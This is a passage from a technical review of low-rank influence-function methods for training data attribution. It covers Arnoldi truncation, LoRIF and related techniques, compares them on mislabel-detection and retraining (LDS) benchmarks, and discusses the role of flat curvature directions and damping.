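| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million | LoRIF, smaller | 334 GiB | 186 h | 223 s |
| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million | LoRIF, larger | 1,335 GiB | 200 h | 844 s |

The larger versions compress the gradients less before the rank-c step. Even the smaller OLMo version stores about 39 KB per example, roughly a thousand times as much as truncation with ten eigenvectors.

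Reading from disk takes up most of the query time when the stored gradients are large. In a test on GPT2-small, loading them took 96% of LoGRA's 211 seconds. Rank-1 storage cut the total to 11 seconds, and the low-rank curvature approximation cut it further to 7. Sending many queries together is much more efficient than sending them one at a time, because the system reads the whole store once per batch instead of once per query.

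The gradient pass takes almost all of the preprocessing time. For the larger Apertus version, computing and storing the gradients took 195 of the 200 hours, and finding the top directions took the other five, so a faster eigenvector method would barely change the total. Li and colleagues shortened the pass by truncating texts to 512 or 1,024 tokens, and used only fine-tuning data. Choe and colleagues estimate that one gradient pass over a full pretraining set costs about as much as one epoch of training, which is often more than a million dollars.

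The extra preprocessing saves time overall only if there are enough queries. The larger OLMo version takes four hours longer to prepare than LoGRA but saves 312 seconds per batch, so it makes up the difference after about 46 batches. The larger Apertus version needs 295 batches, or nearly 300,000 queries. Anyone who wants more accurate scores may accept the extra preprocessing even with fewer queries.

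The storage figures leave out the top directions because their size doesn't grow with the number of examples. For the larger OLMo version, 256 directions per layer take about 26 GB in 32-bit numbers, a small addition to 647 GiB. The omission matters more for the largest GPT2-small configuration, whose 16,384 directions per layer would take about 350 GB on top of 511 GiB of gradients.

### Software

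Several libraries offer the Arnoldi method, but their defaults and upkeep vary. Google Research's *Jax Influence* implements the algorithms of Schioppa and colleagues. It comes with one worked example, on MNIST, and is not an official Google product. The README describes the project as under active development but is undated, so it is worth checking the recent commits before relying on it.

Influenciae, the TensorFlow library that provides DEEL's Arnoldi calculator, has no default for the number of steps or the rank, so the user has to choose both. It can cache intermediate results in memory or on disk. Its Arnoldi method scores individual examples but not groups.

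PyTorch users have more choice, including an Arnoldi class listed in dattri's *Attributors*. By default, it runs up to 100 steps, keeps 100 eigenpairs and adds no damping. These settings are risky because they keep every unconverged pair and leave Ritz values near zero undamped. Keeping 20 pairs and setting a positive δ would be a safer start. The class also forms full gradients before projecting them, so a batch of 32 examples takes 38 GB for a model with 300 million parameters.

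pyDVL supports only PyTorch for influence functions, and it includes Arnoldi and Nyström methods. For large datasets, it splits the scores into chunks and writes them to disk as it goes. Version 0.10.0 dates from April 2025, according to the package index Ecosyste.ms.

Captum's documentation focuses on TracIn and similarity between internal representations, but *Influence Embeddings* (adebayoj) reports that Captum now also includes the Arnoldi method from the 500-step ResNet-18 work. The same page recommends a separate package, InfEmbed, which has a faster Arnoldi implementation and a K-FAC option.

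The Arnoldi classes in Influenciae and dattri reduce each gradient to k numbers, so they compute truncated scores. To get low-rank-plus-damping scores, one has to compute q·g separately and combine it with the k components.

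## Testing the scores on mislabeled and noisy data

The most common test of low-rank scores is whether they can find wrong labels. A researcher changes some labels on purpose, trains a model on the corrupted data, sorts the examples from highest to lowest self-influence and checks how high the corrupted ones rank. The test is convenient because the researcher knows which labels are wrong and has to train only one model.

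A mislabeled example should have high self-influence because the rest of the data doesn't support its label. If a picture of a 7 is labeled 1, the model can learn that label only from the picture itself, so removing the picture would sharply raise the loss on it. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails, each marked as spam or not, and trained a logistic regression. Checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the dataset with fewer checks than going at random or in order of training loss. The ranking also finds errors that weren't added on purpose. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) ranked the MNIST digits with their original labels, and 16 of the top 20 were mislabeled or ambiguous.

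Mislabeled examples are harder to spot when the wrong label is plausible. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced TracIn, trains a model on correct data and then gives 10% of the examples the wrong label to which the model gives the highest probability. A 7 is therefore relabeled as a 1 or a 9 more often than as a 0.

### AUC and average precision

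The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Average precision (AP) is based on ranking the examples from highest to lowest score. The precision at each corrupted example is the share of corrupted examples in the ranking down to and including that example, and AP is the mean of these precisions.

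Suppose two of ten examples are corrupted and rank first and fourth. There are 16 pairs of a corrupted and a clean example, and the corrupted one ranks higher in 14 of them, so the AUC is 87.5%. Corrupted examples make up 1/1 of the ranking down to the first corrupted example and 2/4 down to the second, so the AP, which is the average of these shares, is 75%.

A random ranking has an AUC of about 50% and an AP about equal to the share of corrupted examples. AP is more informative when that share is small. If 256 of 4,096 examples are corrupted and they occupy ranks 193 to 448, the AUC is 95%, but the AP is only 37%. Someone checking the list from the top would read 192 clean examples before finding a corrupted one.

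### Gradient size alone finds many bad labels

For cross-entropy, an example's gradient is Aᵀ(p − y), where A holds the derivatives of the outputs, p holds the predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the label and zeros elsewhere. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a probability of 90%. With the correct label, p − y is (−0.1, 0.1), and with the wrong one it is (0.9, −0.9). The wrong label therefore multiplies the gradient by −9 and the example's self-influence by 81, whatever H is.

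With more classes, a wrong label also changes the gradient's direction, but it still tends to make the gradient much longer. Replacing H⁻¹ with the identity matrix turns self-influence into squared gradient length, which should then find many of the same errors. *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (2024) makes this replacement, averages the result over five slightly perturbed copies of the model, and finds harmful examples in image datasets with real annotation errors. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), even scores from untrained models do better than a random ranking.

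This test is therefore evidence for a low-rank method's curvature estimates only if the method outperforms gradient length. Retraining tests are more sensitive to curvature, and Hong and colleagues found that more accurate Hessians generally gave better scores in those tests.

Normalising the scores weakens the effect of gradient size. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) divides each self-influence score by the sum of the example's top-ranked scores. Doubling an example's gradient quadruples its self-influence but only doubles its scores with other examples, so the normalised score roughly doubles. Dividing by the squared gradient length would remove the effect of size, and any remaining success at detecting mislabeled or noisy examples would have to come from the gradient's direction.

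### Handwritten digits

Schioppa and colleagues ran the test in 2021 on a tenth of MNIST, with 20% of the labels changed at random before training. The table shows their results, in percent, for the network with 800,000 parameters. Their random projection multiplies gradients by a Gaussian matrix and uses no curvature, so it estimates the squared length of the gradient. TracIn with only the last checkpoint computes this squared length exactly. Random selection uses the gradient for a few randomly chosen parameters.

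| Method | AUC, 10 epochs | AP, 10 epochs | AP, 100 epochs | AP, 100 epochs with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 iterations | 98.9 | 95.0 | 43.6 | 87.3 |
| TracIn, last checkpoint | 98.7 | 94.0 | 39.9 | 97.9 |
| TracIn, ten checkpoints | 99.7 | 98.7 | 72.1 | 99.0 |
| Random projection, 10 dimensions | 97.2 | 87.7 | 43.5 | 72.8 |
| Random projection, 100 dimensions | 98.6 | 93.9 | 43.6 | 83.4 |
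| Random selection, 10 parameters | 54.9 | 31.2 | 28.9 | 50.8 |
| Random selection, 100 parameters | 91.8 | 72.6 | 36.2 | 81.5 |
| Arnoldi, rank 10 | 95.0 | 84.0 | 39.5 | 71.3 |
| Arnoldi, rank 100 | 98.2 | 92.9 | 42.3 | 80.2 |

Arnoldi scores lower than random projection in every column. Random projection's AP after 10 epochs has a standard deviation of 0.7, so the gap of 3.7 at rank 10 isn't chance, though the gap of 1.0 at rank 100 could be. LiSSA, which uses the whole Hessian, is only one point ahead of exact gradient length. Schioppa and colleagues concluded that gradient similarity might suit this network and task better. Mucsányi and colleagues call random projection surprisingly strong, given that it treats every eigenvalue as 1.

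The length of training matters far more than the choice between Arnoldi and random projection. After 100 epochs without a penalty on large weights, the network had overfitted, and AP fell by more than 40 points for both methods. As a model learns a wrong label, its prediction p moves towards the label y and the gradient shrinks, so the example no longer stands out. AP fell less for TracIn with ten checkpoints, probably because the early checkpoints were saved before the network memorised the wrong labels.

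### Why truncation can beat the exact Hessian

On the network with 3,000 parameters, Arnoldi beat random projection, and at high enough rank it also beat the exact Hessian. Schioppa and colleagues attribute the second result to the exact Hessian's near-zero eigenvalues, which is consistent with their lemma about noise in flat directions.

This explanation has two weaknesses. If the exact Hessian was computed on all the training data, it had no sampling noise. The weight penalty in this network's training also adds a positive constant to every eigenvalue, so an eigenvalue could be close to zero only if the rest of the loss had negative curvature that almost cancelled it.

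Another possibility is that the correct self-influence detects mislabeled examples less well than the truncated score. Suppose 50 steep directions distinguish wrong labels from right ones, each adding 1 on average to a clean example's score and 2 to a mislabeled one's. If the gradient components are independent and normally distributed, the AUC is 99%. Adding 3,000 flat directions that contribute 1 on average to both kinds of example lowers the AUC to 67%, because these terms add random variation. Truncation would then do better on this test, even though the terms it omits are part of the correct self-influence.

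Kim, Kim and Yang (*GEX*, 2023) got the opposite result on a toy problem. They placed 60 points on two circles, one per class, added ten hard-to-learn points in the middle, and computed the full Hessian of a small network. With damping δ = 100, the full Hessian ranked the ten points almost perfectly, with an AP of 98%. Truncating it to rank 50 gave an AP of 23%, not far above the 14% expected from a random ranking. Damping this heavy probably brings the score close to squared gradient length, so the result is further evidence that gradient size works well for finding such points.

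### Running Arnoldi on the inverse Hessian

Schioppa and colleagues ran Arnoldi on H⁻¹ to target the flattest directions. On the 800,000-parameter network, this raised AP at rank 10 from 84.0% to 91.9% and AUC from 95.0% to 97.9%. At rank 100, it was no better than ordinary Arnoldi.

The eight-point gain at rank 10 is twice the gap between Arnoldi and random projection, though the paper describes it as slight. The gain is also hard to reconcile with the noise explanation, because keeping only the noisiest directions should have made the ranking worse.

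However, the experiment probably didn't isolate the flattest directions. Each multiplication by H⁻¹ used 50 LiSSA iterations. If H is scaled so that its largest eigenvalue is about 1, this caps the weight of any direction with nonnegative curvature at about 50. Directions with curvature well below 0.02 then have nearly equal weights, and Arnoldi can't separate them. It would return arbitrary mixtures of flat directions. An example's components along these mixtures mostly reflect the length of the part of its gradient outside the steep directions, which is close to what random projection measures.

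### Translation data

Arnoldi most clearly outperformed other methods on machine translation. Schioppa and colleagues trained a Transformer on WMT17, a clean German–English dataset of 6 million sentence pairs. They drew 4,096 training pairs, shuffled the English sides of 256 of them, and repeated this five times. A random ranking would have an AP of about 6%.

| Parameters used | Method | Dimensions | AUC | AP |
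|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | Random selection | 100 | 79.3 | 19.7 |
| All layers | Random projection | 10 | 85.6 | 31.3 |
| All layers | Random projection | 20 | 85.2 | 28.0 |
| All layers | Arnoldi | 10 | 92.0 | 47.8 |
| All layers | Arnoldi | 20 | 93.8 | 54.4 |
| Last three decoder layers | Random selection | 1,000 | 81.3 | 22.2 |
| Last three decoder layers | Random projection | 20 | 83.0 | 25.8 |
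| Last three decoder layers | Arnoldi | 20 | 83.7 | 28.5 |

With ten random directions, an estimate of squared gradient length has a typical error of about 45%, so some of Arnoldi's advantage could come from noise in the baseline. But doubling the number of random directions didn't help, which suggests the noise wasn't the main problem and the top eigenspace was a better choice here. Restricting the calculation to the last three decoder layers removed most of Arnoldi's advantage.

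The model never trained on the shuffled pairs, so their scores measure how badly each pair fits what the model has learned, not the effect of removing it from training. The same is true of the next experiment, in which Schioppa and colleagues filtered Paracrawl, a noisy collection of 100 million sentence pairs from the web. They scored every pair with the WMT17 model at rank 10, kept the pairs with the lowest self-influence, and trained new models on them. They measured quality with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how closely translations match human references.

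| Share of pairs kept | Random projection, 10,000 steps | Arnoldi, 10,000 steps | Random projection, 200,000 steps | Arnoldi, 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7 | 17.8 | 8.7 | 19.6 |
| 5% | 18.7 | 24.0 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| 10% | 21.3 | 25.0 | 28.6 | 30.8 |

Training on all the data for 200,000 steps gave a BLEU of 17.8. Filtering with simple rules based on sentence length, near-copies and language, which kept 14% of the pairs, gave 22.6. Keeping the 10% of pairs that Arnoldi ranked cleanest raised BLEU by 13.0 points over using all the data, while random projection, which uses no curvature information, raised it by 10.8. Arnoldi also improved on data that the winning system of a 2018 filtering competition had already cleaned, raising BLEU from 36.3 to 37.4.

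Self-influence is an imperfect guide to whether data is useful. The 1% of examples with the lowest self-influence were mostly very short segments, such as "Statistik Schweiz" paired with "Statistics Switzerland", and training on them alone worked poorly. Data with high self-influence can also be useful, since removing the highest-scoring images from ImageNet reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy, though less than removing the lowest-scoring ones did.

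### A vision transformer

Schioppa and colleagues fine-tuned their 300-million-parameter Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and then changed 10% of the test labels. They computed scores from all the parameters, or from only the 10% or 20% nearest the output.

| Parameters used | Dimensions | Arnoldi AUC | Random projection AUC | Arnoldi AP | Random projection AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10 | 94.2 | 93.9 | 64.4 | 62.3 |
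| Top 10% | 20 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 61.3 | 62.4 |
| Top 20% | 10 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 62.5 | 61.7 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 93.6 | 93.9 | 59.4 | 61.9 |
| All | 10 | 93.1 | 93.2 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| All | 20 | 93.3 | 93.7 | 57.4 | 59.2 |

Arnoldi has the best single result, but it leads in only two of the six comparisons, both at rank 10 in the upper layers. Schioppa and colleagues suggest that curvature may be unnecessary for this model and benchmark.

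A much simpler check, flagging every image where the model's prediction differs from the label, would probably have worked better than either method. The model classified 98.6% of the test images correctly, so among 10,000 images with 1,000 wrong labels, this check would catch about 990 of the wrong labels and raise about 130 false alarms. Almost nine in ten flagged images would be mislabeled.

### Later tests

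Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023, using 20 dimensions for both Arnoldi and random projection. They randomly mislabeled 10% of the examples in each dataset except CIFAR-10-N and CIFAR-100-N, which contain real annotation errors. EL2N is the length of p − y early in training, and GEX is their own method. The table gives AP in percent. AP isn't comparable between rows with different error rates.

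| Data and model | Arnoldi | Random projection | EL2N | GEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 17 | 18 | 96 | 98 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 23 | 26 | 74 | 96 |
| CIFAR-10-N, ResNet-18 | 46 | 46 | 91 | 95 |
| CIFAR-100-N, ResNet-18 | 53 | 54 | 77 | 86 |
| ImageNet, Vision Transformer | 16 | 12 | 38 | 95 |
| ImageNet, MLP-Mixer | 22 | 22 | 42 | 91 |

Kim and colleagues criticize existing scores for approximating the loss linearly and for inverting a Hessian with many zero eigenvalues. They attribute the poor separation of wrong labels to the linear approximation, which makes self-influence quadratic in the gradient. They prove that if gradients follow a single bell-shaped distribution, the distribution of any such score has only one peak, so mislabeled examples can't form a separate group. GEX avoids the quadratic form by briefly fine-tuning the model several times and measuring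 how much each example's loss changes.

The proof is not fully conclusive, because clean and mislabeled examples may have different gradient distributions, and quadratic scores separated them well on MNIST after ten epochs. The ResNets here trained for 200 epochs, so memorised labels probably explain much of the failure. EL2N's success with early predictions supports this explanation.

*Toward Efficient Influence Function* (Zhang and Amiri, 2025) reports the 2025 test closest to a low-rank eigenspace method. Zhang and Amiri flipped 20% of the labels in several two-class language tasks and fine-tuned RoBERTa by training small matrices added to the model. One method they tested uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep the directions in which gradients vary most, roughly the top eigenspace of the empirical Fisher. Another computes the curvature in random Gaussian directions, and a third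 computes it for a random subset of parameters. The table gives AUC for the smallest added matrices, averaged over five runs.

| Method | MRPC | QNLI | QQP | SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full influence | 83.2 | 79.4 | 80.7 | 80.2 |
| PCA | 83.3 | 79.2 | 80.3 | 93.2 |
| Gaussian directions | 82.3 | 78.6 | 79.3 | 93.3 |
| Random parameters | 82.5 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 93.5 |
| No curvature | 68.7 | 63.9 | 66.6 | 81.4 |

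Curvature helps here, since leaving it out lowers the AUC by 12 to 15 points compared with PCA. This is probably because Zhang and Amiri score each training example by its effect on a validation set instead of using self-influence, so the score depends on the gradient's direction as well as its size. But PCA is at most about a point ahead of the random methods, so the choice of directions hardly matters. The fuller calculation again did worse on SST2, where all three compressed methods beat full influence by 13 points.

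Other recent comparisons, including *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025), leave out low-rank eigenspace methods, and no 2026 mislabel test appears to include one. Small differences in any of these tests need to be confirmed with repeated training runs. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) compared 50 trained models on small image datasets and found that the share of wrong labels detected varied widely across models.

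### Grouping errors with influence embeddings

The coordinates in the top eigenspace can also group a model's mistakes. In their 2023 work on error discovery, Wang and colleagues divide an example's component along each kept eigenvector by √λ_i and call the resulting list of numbers its influence embedding, μ. The dot product of two embeddings is the truncated influence score. If two test examples a and b have similar embeddings, every training example t must affect them similarly, because the difference between its two scores is

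μ(t)·(μ(a) − μ(b)) ≤ ‖μ(t)‖ ‖μ(a) − μ(b)‖

Clustering the embeddings with K-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points, therefore collects test examples that the model gets wrong for similar reasons.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of 1,235 models with planted faults. For faults caused by noisy labels, they measured the share of a cluster's top ten examples that belonged to the affected group. It was 67% for natural images and 73% for medical images, compared with 60% and 58% for Domino, an earlier method that uses features from a separate model. On brain recordings, Domino did better, with 90% compared with 81%.

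They also clustered 7,600 news articles by how a BERT classifier handled them. Nine of the 25 clusters had an accuracy of 10% or less, and these nine contained over 90% of the model's 475 errors. In one cluster of 139 articles, most were labeled "science and technology", but the model predicted "business". Many were about the business of technology companies such as Google and Intel, so the labels may have been wrong.

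Gradients would produce some of this grouping even without curvature. In a network's last layer, the dot product of two gradients is (p − y)·(p′ − y′) times the dot product of the layer's inputs, so examples with the same label and the same wrong prediction tend to be grouped together.

Wang and colleagues used the scores on hand X-rays to find both a group of test images that the model handled poorly and the training images responsible. They added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from one of five age groups, but left the test images unchanged. In each case, the worst cluster consisted of test images from that age group, and about 80% of the training images with the most harmful scores for the cluster had been altered. Finding these training images required scores between different examples. A large gradient alone isn't enough to make such a score harmful, because the gradient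 also has to point in a direction that raises the cluster's loss.

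## Testing the scores against retraining: what the small eigenvalues contribute

A score can do well on mislabel tests just by tracking gradient size, and those tests don't measure the effect of removing an example. Retraining tests, such as the linear datamodeling score (LDS), can show whether dropping the small eigenvalues loses anything that matters.

### Arnoldi in the TRAK comparison

In 2023, Park and colleagues used Arnoldi as a baseline for TRAK. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, on its cat and dog images alone, and on ImageNet, and fine-tuned the language model BERT on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. For each task, they drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained five models on each half and averaged the five measurements. They ran the original Arnoldi code, normalised the gradients as Schioppa and colleagues recommend, and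 averaged each baseline's scores over several trained models. Arnoldi was much faster than the iterative solver LiSSA, but its scores were "not very predictive".

Park and colleagues plot Arnoldi's LDS without tabulating it, and their description of the baseline omits the rank and the number of steps. With a single trained model, TRAK reached an LDS of 0.096 on the cat and dog images. They say this was higher than the LDS of every earlier gradient-based method they tried, so Arnoldi's must have been below 0.096 there.

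Methods that don't truncate did badly too.

| Task | TRAK | TracIn | LiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| QNLI | 0.416 | 0.077 | 0.114 |
| ImageNet | 0.188 | 0.008 | 0.037 |

Each value is based on between 1 and 100 trained models, and this variation favours TRAK on QNLI and ImageNet. TracIn uses no inverse Hessian. LiSSA used only the last layer, because with more layers it diverged or ran out of memory. Arnoldi's poor result is therefore weak evidence against truncation. Several other methods also did poorly, and the rank used for Arnoldi is unknown.

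Normalising the gradients may also have hurt Arnoldi. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is, up to sign, 1 − p times the gradient of the classifier's margin, where p is the probability of the correct class. Dividing a gradient by its length removes this factor, so confidently learned examples count as much as uncertain ones. When Park and colleagues removed the same factor from TRAK on the cat and dog images, its LDS fell from 0.499 to 0.391. A drop of that size would not explain a score below 0.096.

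### What the inverse adds to a dot product

In the same set of experiments, removing the inverse curvature matrix lowered TRAK's LDS from 0.499 to 0.056. Li and colleagues found a similar gap on GPT2-small, where adding a damped inverse to the dot product of compressed gradients raised the LDS from 0.058 to 0.312.

These results fit Klochkov and Liu's suggestion that steep directions encode general features, such as sentence structure. The directions that many gradients share contribute most to a dot product, so it gives high scores to examples that resemble the query only in general ways. The inverse Hessian reduces the weight of those directions. This benefit comes from correcting the steep directions, which a low-rank method can do, so it doesn't show whether the score also needs the flat directions.

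Flat directions can add noise as well as signal. TRAK's formula has no δ, but its random projection acts like damping. Adding dimensions makes the projection more faithful and the damping lighter. Park and colleagues found that the LDS rose and then fell as they added dimensions, and they suspect that a smaller projection has a regularising effect. The best number of dimensions increased when they averaged over more models, as one would expect if averaging removes some of the noise in flat directions and makes them more useful.

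### Deleting the flat directions

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test of truncation in their 2025 work on inverse Hessian-vector products. They trained fully connected networks with about 570,000 parameters on 6,144 images from either MNIST or FashionMNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. For each dataset, they trained 5,000 further models to measure the LDS, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the data.

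They first solved (G + δI)x = q for x with an iterative solver, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix and q is the query gradient. The dot product of x with a training gradient is the full damped score. They could not compute the true eigenvectors of G, so they used approximate ones from EK-FAC. They formed five nested subspaces from the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 10⁻¹, 10⁻², 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, then projected x onto each subspace and recomputed the scores and the LDS. With exact eigenvectors, the projected scores would equal the truncated scores, with the rank set by the cutoff.

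On both datasets, the LDS fell as the cutoff rose and excluded more low-curvature directions. Wang and colleagues plot the results over the course of the solve, with large gaps between the curves for different subspaces. They conclude that low-curvature directions are essential for good scores.

The curves also show when each direction starts to help. An ordinary solver converges first in the steep directions. With the MNIST step size of 0.1, a direction with curvature 0.1 gets about two thirds of the way to its final value in 100 steps. A direction with curvature 0.001 needs about 9,000 steps to get that far, and one with curvature 0.00001 needs about 90,000. The LDS kept rising after the steep directions had converged, so the later gains must have come from the flatter ones.

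There are several reasons not to apply the result directly to a large model. Wang and colleagues set the damping δ to 10⁻⁴ to make the effect of flat directions visible, whereas their main experiments on the same two datasets used 0.0052. The table gives λ/(λ + δ), the factor by which damping scales down a typical direction's contribution, at each cutoff.

| Curvature λ | δ = 0.0001 | δ = 0.0052 |
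|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.00001 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

Under the light damping, a direction with curvature 0.001 counts almost as much as the steepest one, but under the damping of the main experiments it counts about a sixth as much. Deleting it should therefore do less harm in the main experiments, though the total harm could still be large if there are many such directions.

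The approximate eigenvectors may have exaggerated the harm from truncation. EK-FAC treats layers separately, so a true steep eigenvector that spans two layers lies partly outside the subspace EK-FAC assigns to its eigenvalue. Projection then deletes some of the steep direction along with the flat ones. Exact eigenvectors from Lanczos would avoid this. The experiment also set its cutoffs by eigenvalue rather than rank, so it doesn't show at what rank k truncation becomes safe.

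### Stopping a solver early adds damping

Flat directions can also go missing when nobody deletes them on purpose. Stopping an iterative solver early has an effect like damping, and Wang and colleagues work out its size. With δ included, the weight along e_i after J steps of size α is

[1 − (1 − α(λ_i + δ))^J] / (λ_i + δ)

To simplify this, let u = αJ(λ_i + δ). When each step is small, (1 − u/J)^J is close to e^(−u), and 1 − e^(−u) behaves much like u/(1 + u). Both are close to u when u is small and close to 1 when it is large, and in between they differ by at most 30%. Substituting the second expression gives

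1 / (λ_i + δ + 1/(αJ))

The solver therefore acts as if the damping were δ + 1/(αJ).

The step size can't exceed about 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, or the solver diverges along the steepest direction. The implicit damping after J steps is therefore at least λ₁/J. Koh and Liang used 5,000 steps. Stopping there would add at least 0.054 to δ for the ResNet-18 that Klochkov and Liu measured, whose largest eigenvalue is 270, and more than 1 for Mistral, whose largest eigenvalue is 5,600. Someone who sets δ to 0.01 and runs the solver for 5,000 steps on either model therefore computes a different score from the one intended.

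A solver's implicit damping matters when the solver serves as the reference for a low-rank method. In the mislabel tests on the 800,000-parameter network, LiSSA ran for ten iterations, so its implicit damping was at least a tenth of the largest eigenvalue. Although LiSSA worked with the whole Hessian, it used little of the curvature information in the flat directions.

Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, reduces the problem by multiplying the remaining error by the damped EK-FAC inverse after each HVP, before taking a step. This lengthens the steps along flat directions. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. The ordinary solver progressed more slowly, and its LDS was very sensitive to the step size.

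### Whether a more accurate inverse gives better scores

ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC solution and improves it, so the change in LDS measures the benefit of a more accurate inverse. The LDS rose in almost every setting. The largest improvement was for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the LDS of scores averaged over several models rose from 0.25 to 0.6. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions about convolutional layers, so ASTRA had more error to correct there.

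Averaging the scores over several trained models often helped ASTRA more than EK-FAC. On FashionMNIST, most of the benefit of the better inverse appeared only after averaging. Wang and colleagues explain that the inverse is the main source of error in some settings, while in others it is the randomness of training or a false assumption in the derivation. A better inverse can't correct those errors. If raising the rank doesn't change LDS on a single model, noise from the random seed may be hiding an improvement.

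Accurate curvature also did better in Hong and colleagues' tests on tiny networks, but neither those tests nor the ASTRA comparison directly measures the effect of rank, because Hong and colleagues truncated every inverse at the same eigenvalue and ASTRA corrects steep and flat directions together. Only the projection experiment on MNIST and FashionMNIST separates steep directions from flat ones.

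### Evidence that a low rank is enough

LoRIF provides the main evidence on the other side. On GPT2-small, Li and colleagues varied r, the number of top singular directions kept per layer. The table gives their values without the further compression that LoRIF normally applies to stored gradients. The shares are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Compressed dimensions, all layers | Directions kept per layer | Share kept | LDS |
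|---|---|---|---|
| 332,000 | 2,048 | 30% | 0.208 |
| 332,000 | all | 100% | 0.214 |
| 1.3 million | none (dot product) | 0% | 0.058 |
| 1.3 million | all | 100% | 0.312 |
| 5.3 million | 4,096 | 4% | 0.353 |
| 5.3 million | 16,384 | 15% | 0.388 |

With 332,000 dimensions, keeping 30% of the directions changes the LDS by only 0.006, which is less than the uncertainty of about 0.011 in each value. The results were also close in a second comparison that compressed the stored gradients as well, with an LDS of 0.139 for 2,048 directions and 0.141 for the full inverse.

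With 5.3 million dimensions, the full inverse doesn't fit in memory, so there is no exact value to compare with. Increasing the number of directions from 4,096 to 16,384 still raised the LDS by 0.035, about three times the uncertainty in each value. The higher score is close to the 0.394 of EK-FAC, which assigns a curvature to every direction of the uncompressed gradient.

These ranks are low only relative to the number of dimensions. GPT2-small has 48 such layers, so keeping 2,048 directions in each gives about 98,000 in total, and keeping 16,384 gives nearly 800,000. Arnoldi users typically keep between 10 and 100 directions for the whole network, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether 100 would be enough.

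Li and colleagues also tested single deletions. They fine-tuned GPT2-small on 1,024 text sequences, removed 50 of them one at a time, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds. With so few sequences, each layer's curvature matrix can have at most 1,024 nonzero eigenvalues, and LoRIF kept 256. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.397 with the measured effects of the deletions. LoGRA, which used the full inverse but a quarter as many compressed dimensions, had 0.365. Keeping more of the gradient evidently helped more than using the full inverse.

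The same pattern appears on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, where retraining would have taken too much compute. Li and colleagues used the tail-patch score instead. They took one training step on the eight top-scoring examples for a query and measured how much the probability of the query text rose. On GPT2-small, this measure had agreed well with the LDS for all the gradient-based methods.

| Method on OLMo | Compression per side | Directions with a known curvature | Tail-patch score |
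|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 128-fold | none | 0.41% |
| LoGRA | 128-fold | all | 0.55% |
| LoRIF | 128-fold | 256 per layer | 0.50% |
| LoRIF | 16-fold | 256 per layer | 0.99% |

The last row has 64 times as many dimensions as the others. In the largest layers, LoRIF estimates the curvature along only about 0.15% of these dimensions and treats the rest as flat, yet it has by far the best score. This suggests that the directions outside the top eigenspace carry useful information, but doesn't prove it, because lighter compression also makes the components along the steep directions more accurate.

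LoGRA-PCA did better than random projection on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, but not on GPT-2. Its advantage on the first two offers some support for truncation, because steep directions may be a better choice than random ones at a fixed number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues' result is compatible with this, since they compared steep directions with all directions.

### Why the two results can both hold

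LoRIF keeps the remaining directions in the score and gives them curvature δ, while Wang and colleagues' projection removes them. A result from Chen and colleagues' 2026 work on sketched metadifferentiation can be used to estimate how this difference affects the LDS.

Take one query and list its exact influence scores for all n training examples, which gives a vector with n entries. Suppose an approximation replaces this vector with its orthogonal projection onto some subspace. Chen and colleagues show that the query's LDS is then roughly

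LDS ≈ length of the projected vector / length of the full vector

Their argument has four steps:

1. Replace the rank correlation with the ordinary correlation, which rises and falls with it if the sums over random subsets are roughly normal.
2. Replace the measured changes with those that the exact scores predict.
3. For random subsets of a fixed size, the correlation between the two sums equals the correlation between the two score vectors.
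4. The scores average nearly zero, so this correlation is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and for an orthogonal projection the cosine is the ratio of their lengths.

If the full vector has length 10 and its projection has length 8, the LDS is about 0.8. This estimate assumes that exact scores predict retraining perfectly. If they are less accurate, the ratio is better read as the share of the full method's LDS that the projection keeps, provided the full method's errors aren't concentrated in particular directions.

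Chen and colleagues derived the formula for their own method, which projects a table of scores and never computes a Hessian. The formula also applies to truncation when the curvature matrix is XᵀX, where X has one training gradient per row. The training gradients' components along an eigenvector e_i are the entries of Xe_i, and these vectors are perpendicular for different eigenvectors. Deleting an eigenvector therefore removes a piece of the score vector perpendicular to the rest, as an orthogonal projection does.

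Suppose the eigenvalues fall as 1/i, an exponent of 1, which is close to the 0.96 that Meterez and colleagues measured. Suppose also that 1,000 of them exceed δ and that the query's component along each e_i has a typical size, about √λ_i. The table gives the correlation of each low-rank score with the full damped score.

| Rank k | Truncation | Low-rank plus damping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.18 |
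| 10 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

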